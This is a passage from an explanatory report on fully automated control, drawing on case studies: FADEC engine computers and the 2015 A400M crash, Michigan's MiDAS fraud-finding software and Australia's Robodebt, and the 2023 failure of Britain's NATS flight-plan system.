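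The computer also enforces the engine's limits. Too much fuel can overheat the turbine, fuel that arrives too quickly can make the airflow through the compressor break down, and a shaft that spins too fast can burst. Older hydromechanical controls metered fuel with cams, springs and valves, and pilots had to watch their gauges to stay within some of the limits. With FADEC, a pilot who suddenly needs full thrust to clear a hill can push the lever all the way without looking down at the gauges.

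The computer acquires and interprets data, selects an action and carries it out, but it controls only fuel. The pilot still decides how much thrust the aircraft needs and can shut the engine down. The computer does not check whether the pilot's demand is sensible. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, *AMC 20-3B Certification of Engines Equipped with Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2020), the control system just responds to a lever movement and may be unable to detect that the movement was a mistake.

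Engine makers first tried partial automation, in which electronic supervisors adjusted a hydromechanical control but had less than 50% authority, according to the FAA (1993). The FAA names Pratt & Whitney's PW2037 of 1983 as the first US commercial engine certified with full-authority digital engine control (FADEC). Regulators accept later designs that pair one full-authority computer with a hydromechanical backup, as well as those with two computer channels and no hydromechanical backup.

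A manual backup adds parts that can fail, and EASA expects routine testing or monitoring to establish that it will work when needed. If pilots have to switch to it themselves, the change must not require exceptional skill. They would also have to keep practising manual fuel control for an emergency that most of them would never meet, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described. Using a second computer as the backup avoids the need for this practice. FADEC therefore meets Young and Stanton's test for complete automation of a sub-task.

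### Two channels on each engine

A typical FADEC has two channels, each able to run the engine alone. If one detects a fault in itself, the other takes over. Most designs also have a dedicated power source, usually an engine-driven alternator, so they keep working if the aircraft loses its electrical supply.

Two channels are not quite enough to survive every fault. When two sensors disagree, the computer needs further evidence to tell which is wrong, but with three it can reject the one that differs from the others. EASA accepts that tolerating any single electrical or electronic fault might require three channels or perfect fault detection, so it asks only for a system that is "essentially" single-fault tolerant. A few simple components may have no duplicate if they are reliable enough, even though thrust control could be lost if one fails. But a single failure must never cause a hazardous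 effect, such as a shaft bursting. Where the control system is the only protection against excessive shaft speed, the calculated chance of an uncontrolled overspeed must be below one in 100 million per engine flight hour.

EASA reports that crews of multi-engine aircraft may not notice a thrust change of less than about 10%, so the designers have to limit such changes with safeguards that do not rely on pilots to detect them.

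Both channels can still fail from the same cause. FAA's *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014) gives identical software in the dual-channel systems of a multi-engine aircraft as an example of a common fault. The FAA has nevertheless not required different software in each channel when the manufacturer follows Level A, the strictest level of the aviation software standard. It always assumes that a software failure will have at least a major effect, because one error could cause every engine to lose thrust.

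### The certification target

Both regulators say that a turbine engine's electronic control system should cause no more than one loss of thrust control per 100,000 engine flight hours. A loss of thrust control occurs when the system can no longer vary thrust between idle and 90% of the maximum, when thrust swings up and down too far, or when the engine no longer responds as the rules require. It therefore counts as a failure even if the engine keeps running. Manufacturers have to support their figure with a numerical analysis of everything that could contribute, from the wiring to the sensor on the pilot's lever.

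Suppose a twin-engined airliner makes a two-hour flight and its engines only just meet the limit. The chance that a particular engine loses thrust control is

2 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 50,000.

One engine or the other will do so on about one flight in 25,000. If the engines fail independently, the chance that both do so on the same flight is

1/50,000 × 1/50,000 = 1 in 2.5 billion.

This is why an aircraft can tolerate a failure rate in each engine that would be alarming for the whole aircraft. Transport aircraft must be able to continue a take-off after one engine fails, and their pilots regularly practise this in simulators.

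The result depends heavily on the engines failing independently. If just 1% of each engine's failures came from a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both on one flight would be about 1 in 5 million, or 500 times as high. The FAA warns that false assumptions of independence and a failure to recognise common causes are leading reasons why safety analyses reach invalid conclusions. EASA lists several things that could affect more than one engine, including lightning, bad data from the aircraft, and errors in the software or its specification. But its safety assessment for the engine control system is mainly meant to address faults that affect a single engine.

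### The reliability record

Regulators used the older hydromechanical controls as their benchmark. Under the FAA's guidance, electronic systems should be at least as safe and reliable, and the limit is meant to keep new systems on a par with comparable ones already in service. Both agencies say that dual-channel systems and systems with backups have had excellent safety and reliability in service.

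Few public figures allow a direct comparison of failure rates before and after the change to FADEC. Engines also improved mechanically over the same decades, so a fall in engine failures would not by itself show how much FADEC had contributed. Four decades of airline flying support the claim that full authority has been acceptable, but they don't show how much safer the computers are than the cams and springs they replaced.

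Regulators have become confident enough to let engines depend more on the aircraft's systems. They used to require engines to be able to run safely without any air data from the aircraft, such as airspeed and altitude. They now ask only that the control system cope with any single failure in that data, because aircraft systems have become more reliable and engines more closely connected to them.

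### Three engines out of four

The Airbus A400M is a military transport aircraft with four large turboprops, engines in which a turbine drives a propeller. On 9 May 2015, an A400M intended for Turkey took off from Seville on its first flight and crashed about three minutes later, based on times from the Aviation Safety Network.

Spain's military accident investigators confirmed that engines 1, 2 and 3 of the crashed A400M stuck at one power setting after lift-off and did not respond normally to the crew, according to an Airbus statement in Australian Aviation's *Investigators say engines stuck in ‘flight idle’ on crashed A400M* (2015). Engine 4 responded. When the crew moved the levers to flight idle, the lowest power setting used in the air, the three engines reduced power and then stayed at idle despite the crew's attempts to increase power again.

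The investigators' full report is confidential, but *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) draws on extracts from it and on three people familiar with the inquiry. They said the engines had frozen at maximum power, which made the aircraft climb and speed up. Air traffic controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the pilots reduced thrust, not knowing that they could not restore it. The aircraft hit power lines and crashed in a field.

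According to STRASAM's *Airbus A400M Atlas, Military Cargo Aircraft of Turkish Air Force (Part 9)*, two test pilots, Jaime de Gandarillas and Manuel Regueiro, and two flight test engineers, Gabriel García Prieto and Jesualdo Martínez, died. The other two people on board survived with serious injuries.

### The missing data

The three engine computers lacked their torque calibration parameters. Torque is the twisting force in a shaft, and an engine's power is its torque multiplied by the speed at which the shaft turns. Each computer needs these parameters, which are different for every engine, to calculate the engine's power from its measurements.

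Airbus workers had installed the engine software at the company's facilities. The investigators found that the first attempt failed and wiped the data for three engines, and that the later upload did not restore it. A second channel does not provide a backup if both channels are missing the same data.

The computers then responded as designed, according to industry experts quoted in Reuters' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe*. An engine computer that can't interpret its measurements limits what the engine does, to stop a fault from causing more damage. This is a reasonable response when the other three engines are working. One of Reuters' sources on the project said no one had foreseen the same fault in three engines at once.

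The FAA had addressed part of this danger in guidance a year before the crash. It cautioned that a single failure leaving an engine at high thrust and unresponsive to the throttle could be catastrophic in some conditions. In such a case, the aircraft would need a modified engine control or an independent system to deal with the failure.

### Why nobody found the fault on the ground

While the A400M was on the ground, its pilots got no alert about the missing data, because the system was designed to give the first warning only once the aircraft reached 400 feet. Aircraft often suppress less urgent alerts during take-off to avoid distracting the pilots, but that would not explain the lack of a warning while the aircraft was parked.

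This arrangement dated from the A400M's first flight in 2009. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that regulators reviewed it in 2014, when new engine software was coming out, and approved it because a failure was unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks. In the NRC's terms, they had credited a human action. The system had full authority over fuel in flight, but its safety depended on the people who loaded and checked its software in the factory.

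In October 2014 the engine makers' consortium, Europrop International, warned Airbus and EASA that installation errors could cause a loss of engine data and that technicians might not be alerted before take-off. The consortium was concerned about human error, whereas the investigators attributed the later data loss to a technical problem during installation. They still concluded that the precautions taken after the warning were insufficient and that the warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the installation process.

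A routine software check might not have caught the missing calibration data. The FAA and EASA both ask for confirmation that the correct version is present after loading, but a computer can have the correct version of the program and still lack its calibration data. Someone would have to check for the data separately, or the computer would have to test for it and prevent the engine from starting if it was missing.

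Airbus and Europrop also disagreed about who should have loaded the software. Europrop argued that its own staff should have done it, with its own equipment, under civil aviation rules. Airbus said it had authority under military rules, and Spanish officials agreed. Airbus also said that the design did not meet its specifications, which Europrop denied, according to Hepher's sources. Earlier, Fortune (2015) cited a German newspaper report that the software had no known bugs and that the fault lay in its installation. The design and the installation could both be partly at fault, since correct installation matters much more when the design lets a failed installation go unnoticed.

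Some experts argued that the pilots could have ignored the controllers and climbed to a safer height before adjusting the power. But reducing power is the obvious response when there is too much, and the pilots had no reason to expect that the change would be irreversible. The investigators found that the pilots had no training for this situation and that the aircraft's troubleshooting system did not help them. As with MCAS, the last defence was the crew's ability to diagnose an unfamiliar fault within seconds.

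### What happened to the A400M programme

Spain, Britain, Germany, Turkey and Malaysia grounded their A400Ms, DW reported, and France limited its aircraft to the most urgent flights. Spain also suspended Airbus's permission to test-fly new A400Ms. Ten days after the crash, Airbus asked operators to check the engine control units on every aircraft. Airbus said it had found no similar fault on any delivered aircraft, according to AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015). Its strategy chief, Marwan Lahoud, said there was no structural fault but "a serious final assembly quality problem", DW reported.

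European NATO customers received an instruction not to use the Airbus computer system that had loaded the software. EASA also warned operators, in an emergency directive, of reduced control if two or more engines were affected. Britain resumed flying in mid-June 2015, and Airbus delivered another aircraft to France a few days later. The programme was already late and over budget, but it continued. Airbus had delivered 34 of the 174 aircraft on order by November 2016 (Airbus, 2016) and delivered the hundredth in May 2021 (Airbus, 2021).

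The publicly reported remedies concerned how software was installed and checked, and none gave pilots a manual fuel control. A manual control that did not need the calibration data might have saved this crew, but every A400M would have had to carry the extra parts, and its pilots would have had to practise using them. Detecting the missing data before take-off would have been a simpler way to deal with the same fault.

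### The conditions that justified full authority

FADEC has a narrow function. Its goal is easy to state, its inputs are measurable, and engineers can test it on the ground across most of the conditions it will meet. The computers stayed within that function during the crash, although each one responded to its own engine as if the other engines were working normally.

The case also included a measured failure rate, but this did not protect against several failures on the same flight. The A400M fleet reached 100,000 flight hours in May 2021, or about 400,000 engine hours, for which the certification limit would allow four losses of thrust control. The Seville crash involved three on a single flight, so a fleet could stay within the limit and still have such an accident.

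The engines in the crash did not fail independently. Each had its own computer, but the same installation process had prepared all the computers and left three of them with the same fault. The remaining condition was that the crew could fly safely with one engine lost, but this common-cause failure left them with only one engine that still responded.

Independence therefore has to cover maintenance as well as machinery. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft far from land already try to avoid having one person do the same job on both engines before a flight, so that one mistake does not disable both. A new aircraft cannot fly until all its engines have software, so a check on the ground is especially valuable. A fail-safe stop that prevents an engine from starting on the ground causes a delay, but the same response in flight could bring down the aircraft.

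## Michigan's automated fraud decisions, 2013 to 2015

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to accuse claimants of fraud, rule against them and start collecting the money, in many cases without any employee reviewing the file. The agency later reversed most of those findings. A wrong decision on a benefit claim may look no different from a right one to the agency that makes it, so the agency may not notice the error right away.

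The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), took over most of the agency's work from a 30-year-old mainframe. Lynda Robinson, an agency spokeswoman, told Northern Express that the purpose of MiDAS was to discover fraud and so free up resources to help people who qualified for benefits. Around the same time, the agency cut its staff, by about a third according to press accounts.

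### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The software company FAST Enterprises built MiDAS, and the agency supplied the decision rules, known as logic trees. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process. The table matches each step to one of the four functions of a task.

| Step | Function | What happened |
|---|---|---|
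| Compare records | Acquiring information | MiDAS flagged differences between employers' wage reports and claims |
| Question the claimant | Acquiring information | MiDAS sent a multiple-choice form and allowed 10 days for an online reply or 14 for a paper one |
| Apply the logic trees | Working out what it means | MiDAS treated silence, and certain answers, as proof of intentional fraud |
| Issue a finding | Deciding | MiDAS recorded the fraud, usually at night |
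| Demand payment | Acting | MiDAS sent notices, then a demand if nobody appealed within 30 days |
| Collect | Acting | MiDAS intercepted tax refunds, and the agency took part of the person's wages if the refunds fell short |

MiDAS could not establish intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. Some multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant also said that any false information was unintentional.

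Employees could carry out any of these stages except generating the questionnaire, and they often opened a case that the software then finished. In the two cases against one claimant, Khadija Cole, MiDAS changed the status from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds.

Many mismatches arose because people claimed benefits by the week, but employers often reported pay by the quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. For example, a cook might earn $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job and collect $300 a week in benefits for the other six. Spread evenly, her wages would come to $500 a week, so she would appear to have worked in the weeks when she reported no earnings. If she then missed the questionnaire, the logic trees would lead to a finding of fraud.

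Michigan charged a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, on top of repayment and interest. At the maximum, the cook would owe the $1,800 she received and a $7,200 penalty, or $9,000 before interest. The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo, a real claimant, $7,095 for overpaid benefits and $28,380 as a penalty.

### Notices that people did not see

Because failure to reply led to a fraud finding, the outcome depended heavily on whether the questionnaire reached the claimant. The agency's new form did not include the facts behind the suspicion or a warning about the consequence of not replying. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised on the project, had recommended clearer wording.

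The agency often wrote to people long after they had stopped claiming. Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, the questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, and the finding followed a year later. She had received an email asking her to check the account, but she said it gave no sign of anything important. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and several letters to her came back undelivered, but the agency still collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

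People who did receive the finding got two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. One explained the overpayment and the other contained the accusation. Neither mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal if there was a good reason for the delay.

Two of the claimants made admissions about their own conduct. Cahoo had deleted some of the agency's emails, and Mendyk had misreported her wages by mistake. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the four remaining claimants had received some notice before they lost any money, and that none had lost benefits they were still receiving. The court gave two supervisors immunity because no clearly established law forbade these procedures. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

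### How many findings were wrong

In December 2016 the agency said it had reviewed 22,427 fraud cases and overturned 93% of them, FOX 17 (2016) reported. That is about 20,900 cases, but perhaps somewhat fewer people, since one person could have several cases. A published summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, attributes this review to the state's auditor, but the agency announced it as its own. The auditor had separately found the computer wrong in more than 90% of appealed cases, according to WDET's *Levin*.

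*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the agency's final figures, which cover findings that nobody had appealed. The numbers of reversals in the table are calculated from the agency's percentages.

| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
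| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

If the 40,195 automated cases include the 22,427 that the agency reviewed first, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest. That would explain why the overall reversal rate fell from 93% to 85%.

The agency said that in most reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at finding overpayments than fraud, although the agency authorised it to punish people for both.

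The agency also reversed some findings because evidence was missing. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it said that it reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do. A few of those claimants may have hidden earnings, but the agency had imposed fraud penalties without evidence that could support them.

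### What the comparison can show

The error rate was 85% without an investigator and 44% with one, but the difference may not be due to the investigators, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. According to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. People who replied had a chance to explain themselves that those who never saw the questionnaire did not have. The replies alone could account for the lower error rate.

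The groups may not be cleanly separated. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the computer log listed the final stages as automatic processing that ran within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Staff also applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, so an examiner who followed a rule that silence meant fraud would reach the same result as the software. The 44% figure is therefore good evidence that adding a person did not make the process reliable, but it does little to show how much an independent reviewer could have helped. To measure that, the agency would have had to send a random share of flagged cases to reviewers who could contact claimants and depart from the logic trees.

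### Twenty-two months without an alarm

MiDAS was working as designed, so there was no malfunction to report. The most visible result was a large increase in detected fraud. The agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times its yearly average (Michigan Public, 2015). Penalties and interest increased one of its funds from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016 (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). An agency that expected better software to catch more fraud could see these figures as a success.

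The only routine check on a finding was an appeal by the person accused, who had to receive the notice, understand it, and respond within 30 days. In the final review, 4,955 findings had been resolved through appeals and 62,784 had not been appealed, so appeals tested only about 7% of the total. The appeal rate was low partly because few of the accused knew about the decisions in time, so it doesn't show how many accepted them.

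Appeals were also slow. The number of appeals of all kinds awaiting a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In December 2014, the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who later led a class action. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before it had considered his evidence, according to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency cleared him in September and returned the money.

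A small sample could have exposed the problem within weeks. If 85% of automated findings were wrong, the chance that five randomly chosen ones would all be right was

0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 = about 1 in 13,000.

The reviewer would have needed weekly payslips or similar evidence, since a check against the logic trees would have approved every case.

CSG had advised that MiDAS should recommend decisions for an examiner to review. Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The record does not show which director he warned.

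Sharon Moffett-Massey became director in April 2014, and her name appeared on the questionnaires and findings as the person who authorised them. She testified that she knew of no problems with the system despite bad press. She had it shut off in August 2015 after staff told her it was finding fraud too often.

Other employees heard from the people affected but could do little for them. Debra Singleton, who led the unit that collected overpayments, had no power to stop collection. When callers disputed a finding, her staff told them to hang up and ring customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. A task analysis that followed one complaint from the first call to a corrected record would have revealed this gap.

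The agency could also suspend automated fraud findings with little disruption, because it could keep performing its essential function of paying benefits to people who qualified. This fail-safe stop was available throughout, but the agency lacked a reliable way of learning that it should use it.

### Repayment, lawsuits and a new system

Switching off the automated findings did not undo those already made. The agency took two years to finish reviewing them, and collection continued for much of that time. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement to halt collection until staff had reviewed each case, with a deadline of late February, according to the Associated Press (2017). Jason Doss, a Ford worker, still lost about $200 from each of his next few weekly pay cheques, Bridge Michigan reported. The state also reassigned Moffett-Massey in January, another Associated Press (2017)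 story reported.

The wider settlement followed in February. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to send findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection during appeals. Trained staff were already making all fraud decisions. Michigan also passed a law banning fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

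By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. This was far less than it had demanded, partly because it had never collected many of the penalties.

Bauserman's class action sought compensation as well as refunds. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. That excluded anyone whose money the agency first took during roughly the first 17 months of MiDAS, however late they found out. In 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages over constitutional violations like those alleged. The state then agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022).

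A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, when the class had about 3,200 members, according to Bridge Michigan. That works out to an average of $6,250 per member before legal fees. In July, the agency was still asking claimants to return the forms they needed to get paid (*Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release*, 2024).

The agency had decided in 2022 to replace MiDAS at a cost of $78 million and expected the new system to be fully working by 2025. It launched the replacement, MiUI, in 2026 after taking its online services down for a week to move the records. In CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*, the agency's director, Jason Palmer, said that people who could not file during the shutdown would face no penalty. He added that some might receive a notice saying they were late, but staff would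 deal with it.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019, with a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme compared tax office records of people's annual income with the fortnightly earnings they had reported while receiving benefits. If they did not explain a mismatch, it averaged the annual income over the fortnights and used the averages to calculate a debt. Previously, staff had investigated mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do that work, and some had to find payslips from years earlier.

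The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that, before the launch, officials had received legal advice that averaging was inconsistent with the law. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Appeals failed to serve as a warning there too. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings and the tribunal did not publish them, so they helped the individuals concerned but the scheme continued. It ended only after the government conceded in a 2019 court case that one such debt was unlawful.

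By then it had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people. The first class action settlement cancelled or refunded the debts and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### Were the rules at fault, or the automation?

A defender of full authority could argue that both governments automated bad rules, and that clerks following the same rules would have made the same mistakes. Michigan's review gives this some support. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, and it attributed 72% of those reversals to averaged wages. If it had never averaged wages, and those cases had no other fault, the reversal rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Bad data may also have contributed. Government Technology reported that judges' decisions and internal records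 suggested problems with information converted from the old mainframe, though officials would neither confirm nor deny this.

The agency's decisions were still unreliable after staff took over again. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the decisions they heard. That figure cannot be compared with the 85%, because it covers all kinds of decision and only those that people disputed, but it gives little reason to assume that human review fixes the problem.

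The defence is weaker on the law. The US Department of Labor told Michigan in September 2015 that an automated system could not make fraud findings and that each one required a complete investigation. The state agency disputed this, but if the department was right, making findings without a human decision was itself unlawful, and better wage data would not have fixed that.

Automation also shaped the rules. The agency designed its new questionnaire to produce answers that MiDAS could process easily, which left little room for explanations that might have shown an honest mistake. The software could also apply a bad rule to many more people than the old process had.

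Before MiDAS, some employees had been reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. CSG had identified this reluctance as a problem and urged the agency to change its culture. The reluctance may have let some real fraud through, but it also made employees less likely to apply a bad rule, and the agency lost that check when it let the software decide.

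## Britain's flight-plan system, 2023

On 28 August 2023, the software that prepares flight plans for Britain's air traffic controllers received one plan it could not process and shut itself down within 20 seconds, whereas Michigan's software had kept running while it made wrong decisions. Controllers kept the aircraft safe, but the shutdown disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

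NATS, the company that controls aircraft en route over Britain, published its own investigation. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, also appointed an independent panel, whose findings appear in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

### What the system converts, and for whom

Airlines flying in Europe send a plan for each flight to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. The plan gives the route as a series of named points called waypoints. Eurocontrol converts the plan into a European format, adds more waypoints and sends it to each country that needs it.

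Britain's flight-data system is older than this format and cannot read it. A program called FPRSA-R (Flight Plan Reception Suite Automated – Replacement) therefore picks out the British part of the route and translates it. Controllers then see each aircraft's type, route, height and expected times on their screens.

FPRSA-R has full authority over translating flight plans. Nobody approves its translations, and staff type in only the few plans it rejects. The work is essential because controllers cannot safely handle normal traffic without the data. Between September 2018 and the day of the failure, the system processed over 15 million plans without causing a delay.

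### Two places called DVL

The plan that stopped the system was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It contained the airline's original route and a longer list of waypoints that included extra ones from Eurocontrol. FPRSA-R used the longer list to identify the points where the flight would enter and leave British airspace, then searched for their names in the original route.

| Name sought | Place intended | In the airline's original route? |
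|---|---|---|
| APSOV | Entry to British airspace | Yes |
| SITET | Exit from British airspace | No |
| ETRAT | Next waypoint after the exit | No |
| DVL | Deauville, France | Yes, but meaning Devil's Lake, North Dakota |

Airlines do not have to list the exit point, so the software correctly tried the next waypoint when it could not find SITET. But it matched waypoints only by name, and two places about 4,000 nautical miles apart were both called DVL. As a result, the flight appeared to leave British airspace hours before entering it.

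FPRSA-R could not extract a route between those points, so it disconnected itself from the flight-data system as a fail-safe. NATS explains that wrong data could have endangered aircraft. It also told the panel that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, and that stopping would set off an alarm and bring an engineer.

### The backup received the same plan

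A second computer immediately took over, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. The two computers were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. These precautions protect against a power cut or a broken part, but both computers ran the same software.

Suppose, as a rough estimate from the earlier record, that each computer fails on one plan in 15 million. If the failures were independent, both would fail on only about one plan in 225 trillion. With identical software, any plan that makes the first computer fail in this way also makes the second fail, so the combined rate is still one in 15 million. At the volume NATS handles, that is about once every five years.

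This was a common-cause failure, like the missing engine data on the A400M. NATS does use different software in the backups for some of its most safety-critical systems, including radio and radar. It told the CAA panel that developing and checking a second version is expensive. Neither NATS nor its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of another air traffic company that used different backup software for flight plans.

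A cheaper protection would have been to keep the backup from receiving a message that had just stopped the main computer. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have included this.

### Six hours to deal with one message

The times below come from the two investigations. The traffic limits are for all British airspace.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The plan arrives, both computers stop and manual entry begins |
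| 08:59 | On-site engineers try restarting the software |
| 09:06 | They contact a more specialised engineer, who is on call at home |
| 10:12 | The engineer agrees to come in for a full restart |
| 10:45 | Eurocontrol tells airlines about the coming restrictions |
| 11:00 | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 11:47 | The engineer arrives |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its own design expert |
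| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The store of flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | The design expert calls the supplier |
| 12:58 | The supplier tells staff how to isolate the message |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 13:26 | FPRSA-R processes test plans |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 14:32 | NATS considers the system fully restored |
| 15:24 | NATS begins easing the restrictions |
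| 18:03 | The last restriction ends |

Each on-site engineer covered 50 to 60 systems and knew the standard checks and restarts. The on-call engineer knew roughly five systems in more depth. Engineers at that level normally work on site on weekdays, but this was a bank holiday with no maintenance planned. NATS based the engineering roster on the engineering work it expected, although the day was one of the busiest of the year for flying.

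The on-call engineer first guided the on-site team by video. A full restart included switching the hardware off and on, which the on-site team was not allowed to do alone. The engineer took an hour and 35 minutes to reach the site, partly because of traffic, and the full restart failed as well.

No restart could have worked while the bad plan was still waiting to be sent. A separate message switch sends plans to FPRSA-R and deletes each one only after FPRSA-R confirms that it has finished processing the plan. FPRSA-R had stopped before confirming the bad plan, so each time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R stopped again.

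Staff had followed their procedure and set up a "pause queue" to hold new messages. The bad plan was already in a different queue, but they believed they had stopped all data from reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single faulty plan and looked for a more complicated fault inside FPRSA-R. Its log recorded when the system had stopped but did not clearly identify the cause, and even the design expert had not seen that fault message before.

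Frequentis Comsoft had built both the message switch and FPRSA-R, and its engineers understood how the two systems worked together. About 20 minutes after NATS called, they told the switch's operator to move the waiting messages into a separate queue. They could restore the service without yet knowing why the plan had caused the failure.

A login problem then contributed to a further 26-minute delay. Only one of the two FPRSA-R servers had the password database, and staff had started the other one. The engineer typed the correct password, but the server could not verify it.

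### How much an earlier call could have saved

NATS had a four-hour store of flight data, but four hours and 26 minutes passed before anyone knew how to isolate the message. The building-supplies company in the earlier example had a similar gap, because it could wait only four hours for a diagnosis that took five.

NATS calculated that if the engineer had not had to travel, the problem would have been solved at about 11:23, too late to avoid the first restrictions. NATS assumed that every other step would have happened in the same order, but someone could have called the supplier while the engineer was driving.

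Automatic processing resumed an hour and 48 minutes after the call to Frequentis Comsoft. If NATS had called at 10:12, when remote repair had failed, and the supplier had taken the same time, processing would have resumed at noon. Restrictions would still have begun at 11:00, but NATS might have avoided the much tighter limits that followed. The noon estimate is probably optimistic, because NATS engineers had already ruled out possible causes before the actual call, which helped the supplier work faster.

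The staff followed their procedure, which took them through the levels of support in order and did not say when to skip one or call two at once. At 10:58 the incident team discussed contacting the design expert, but another 55 minutes passed before anyone did. NATS had no single list of supplier contacts, and nobody was in charge of the whole incident.

### Sixty plans an hour

FPRSA-R typically handles 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times, and about 900 at its peak. The CAA panel estimated that the manual fallback could handle about 60 an hour. The control centre in Swanwick had seven terminals available, so each could handle roughly one plan every seven minutes.

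More typists might not have fixed this. During the failure, all incoming flight data came out of one printer, in a different format that staff had to translate by hand. The control centre at Prestwick had two more terminals, but its staff were trained only to make minor changes, not to enter whole plans.

With 800 plans arriving an hour, the backlog formula gives

(800 − 60) × 6 = 4,440 plans

after six hours. At 700 an hour, it gives 3,840. The real backlog would have been smaller, because NATS reduced the traffic to suit the fallback. At its tightest, the limit was 30 flights an hour, which is even lower than the 60 plans that staff could enter. They also had to enter changes for aircraft already in the air, and the restrictions could not stop those or flights leaving from outside the European region. Staff did find room for 365 extra flights that they judged safe to exempt.

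The four-hour store of flight data gave NATS less time than it appeared to, because aircraft change speed, height and route, and the stored plans become less accurate every minute. NATS estimates that after about two hours, staff can no longer keep up with the changes by hand. Yet some employees had expected restrictions only near the end of the four hours. One checklist for the fallback covered an outage of up to an hour.

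NATS concluded that storing more flight plans would help little, because most of the extra plans would be out of date. NATS also has to impose restrictions well before the stored data runs out, because many flights take off hours before they reach Britain.

Once FPRSA-R was working again, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes. The backlog of passengers took much longer to clear because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and planes in late August had few empty seats for people whose flights had been cancelled. Bristol Airport was still dealing with the effects a week later.

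### Who bore the cost

Airlines cancelled over 1,600 flights, according to the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). About 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of more than three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays.

The CAA panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Airlines bore about £65 million of this, mainly for meals, hotels and replacement flights. Airports lost several million pounds. NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million, or roughly 2% of the total, plus the cost of repairs.

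Passengers were entitled to care and a replacement flight, but not to the fixed compensation that airlines owe for some delays, because the failure counted as an "extraordinary circumstance". Many had to cover their own expenses and claim the money back later. One woman stranded abroad with her child spent £900 on accommodation, taxis, clothing and food, and the airline offered her only the price of the original flight. The panel could not calculate passengers' total losses, partly because airlines refused to help it survey the people affected.

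NATS has targets for minutes of delay, but cancelled flights don't count towards them. Its procedures for managing incidents also did not include weighing the benefits of restricting air traffic against the harm to airlines and passengers. It therefore had weaker reasons to prevent a long shutdown than the people a shutdown would harm.

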